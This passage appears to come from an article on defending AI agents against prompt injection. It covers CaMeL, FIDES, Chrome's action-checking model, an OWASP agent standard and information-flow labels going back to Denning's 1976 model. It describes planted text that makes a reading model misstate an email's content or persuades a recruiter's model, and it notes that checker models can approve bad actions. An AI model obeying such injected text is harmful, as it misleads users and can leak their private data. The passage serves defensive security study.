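CaMeL does not protect against a wrong answer that breaks no flow rule, as its paper acknowledges. If an employee asks what O'Reilly is complaining about, planted text could make the reading model reply that O'Reilly is delighted. CaMeL would not block this reply, because the employee is allowed to read it, no tool does anything unexpected, and every label is correct. For the same reason, it would not stop the CV that persuades a recruiter's model.

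CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so its planner would have treated the attacker's text in SearchLeak and CoSnitch as genuine and planned accordingly. A correct policy could still have stopped private mail from going to an outside site, but the defence against this kind of attack would depend entirely on the labels.

### Browsers and other successors

Microsoft researchers took a more flexible approach in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Their planner, FIDES, still decides one step at a time and can read tool results as it goes. Code tracks how trustworthy and how secret each part of the planner's input is, and restricts the planner's tool calls accordingly. The planner can also store an untrusted result in a variable and refer to it without reading it, so that the restrictions don't tighten unnecessarily.

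Agents that operate a computer through its screen are hard to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write all the branches in advance, such as what to do if a login box appears. Planted text cannot add a new branch, but a misleading screen may steer the agent into the wrong existing one. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a computer-use benchmark, a much larger loss than in AgentDojo.

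Google has adopted some of these ideas in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) describes a second model that checks whether each action proposed by the browsing agent serves the user's goal. This model receives information about the proposed action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Google credits the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

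The checker is a model too, and it can approve a bad action whose description looks reasonable. Chrome therefore also restricts which sites the agent may read from and act on during a task. This is similar to the browser's older rule that a page from one site can't freely read another site's data.

Developers who want such checks in their agents may eventually be able to follow a common standard. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is intended for "practical runtime enforcement", which means checking what an agent does while it is running. OWASP already had guidance on agents' risks, identities and testing.

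In the same announcement, Steve Wilson said that security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around it. CaMeL is based on the same assumption. The announcement gives the standard's purpose but no technical details, so it does not show what the standard would stop. Whatever the standard's format, a company would still have to decide that O'Reilly's prices may go to O'Reilly and not to Jones.

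### An idea from the 1970s

The labels in CaMeL and FIDES are a form of information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning modelled mathematically in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, every piece of data belongs to a security class, and rules determine which classes it may flow into. When a program combines two pieces, the result belongs to a class at least as restricted as both.

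With lists of permitted readers, this means taking the people who appear on both lists:

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, staff and O'Reilly may read O'Reilly's total, and staff and Jones may read Jones's total. Only staff may read a report that contains both. The program can send a value to a group of recipients only if all of them are on the value's list of readers.

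Denning's model also covers information that leaks without anyone copying it. For example, a program might fetch a certain public web page only if O'Reilly spent more than $10,000. The request contains no sales figure, but someone who runs the site and knows the program can learn whether O'Reilly passed that amount. The remedy is to apply the label on O'Reilly's total to everything the program does as a result of the comparison. CaMeL has a strict mode that does this, although information may still leak through other signs, such as the program's running time.

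Web developers have used a simpler version for decades. Perl, a language behind many early websites, has a "taint mode" that marks data from outside the program. Perl then blocks that data from certain dangerous operations, such as running a shell command, until the program has checked it.

Language models create a problem for all systems that label data with restrictions on who may receive it. Once a model has read emails from O'Reilly and Jones, everything it writes must carry both sets of restrictions, so it can't reply to either of them. Researchers called this label creep long before language models existed. It builds up gradually in an ordinary program, but a model can produce it with a single answer.

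CaMeL's contribution is to get around this by having the planner turn the employee's request into a short program before the system reads any email. The interpreter can then track each value separately, as it could in a program written by a person. Labels and interpreters already existed, but until recently no software could write a suitable program from an ordinary office request.

Classifiers loosely resemble older tools such as spam filters, which judge messages by their content, and web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website for signs of SQL injection and other attacks. Companies use these firewalls as a temporary defence or to catch mistakes, but they still fix the vulnerable query. Prompt injection may have no equivalent fix, so applications often have to rely more on the classifier.

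Training a component to resist attackers has no close precedent in application security. Developers never had to train a database to execute one author's SQL over another's, or to check after every update that it still did.
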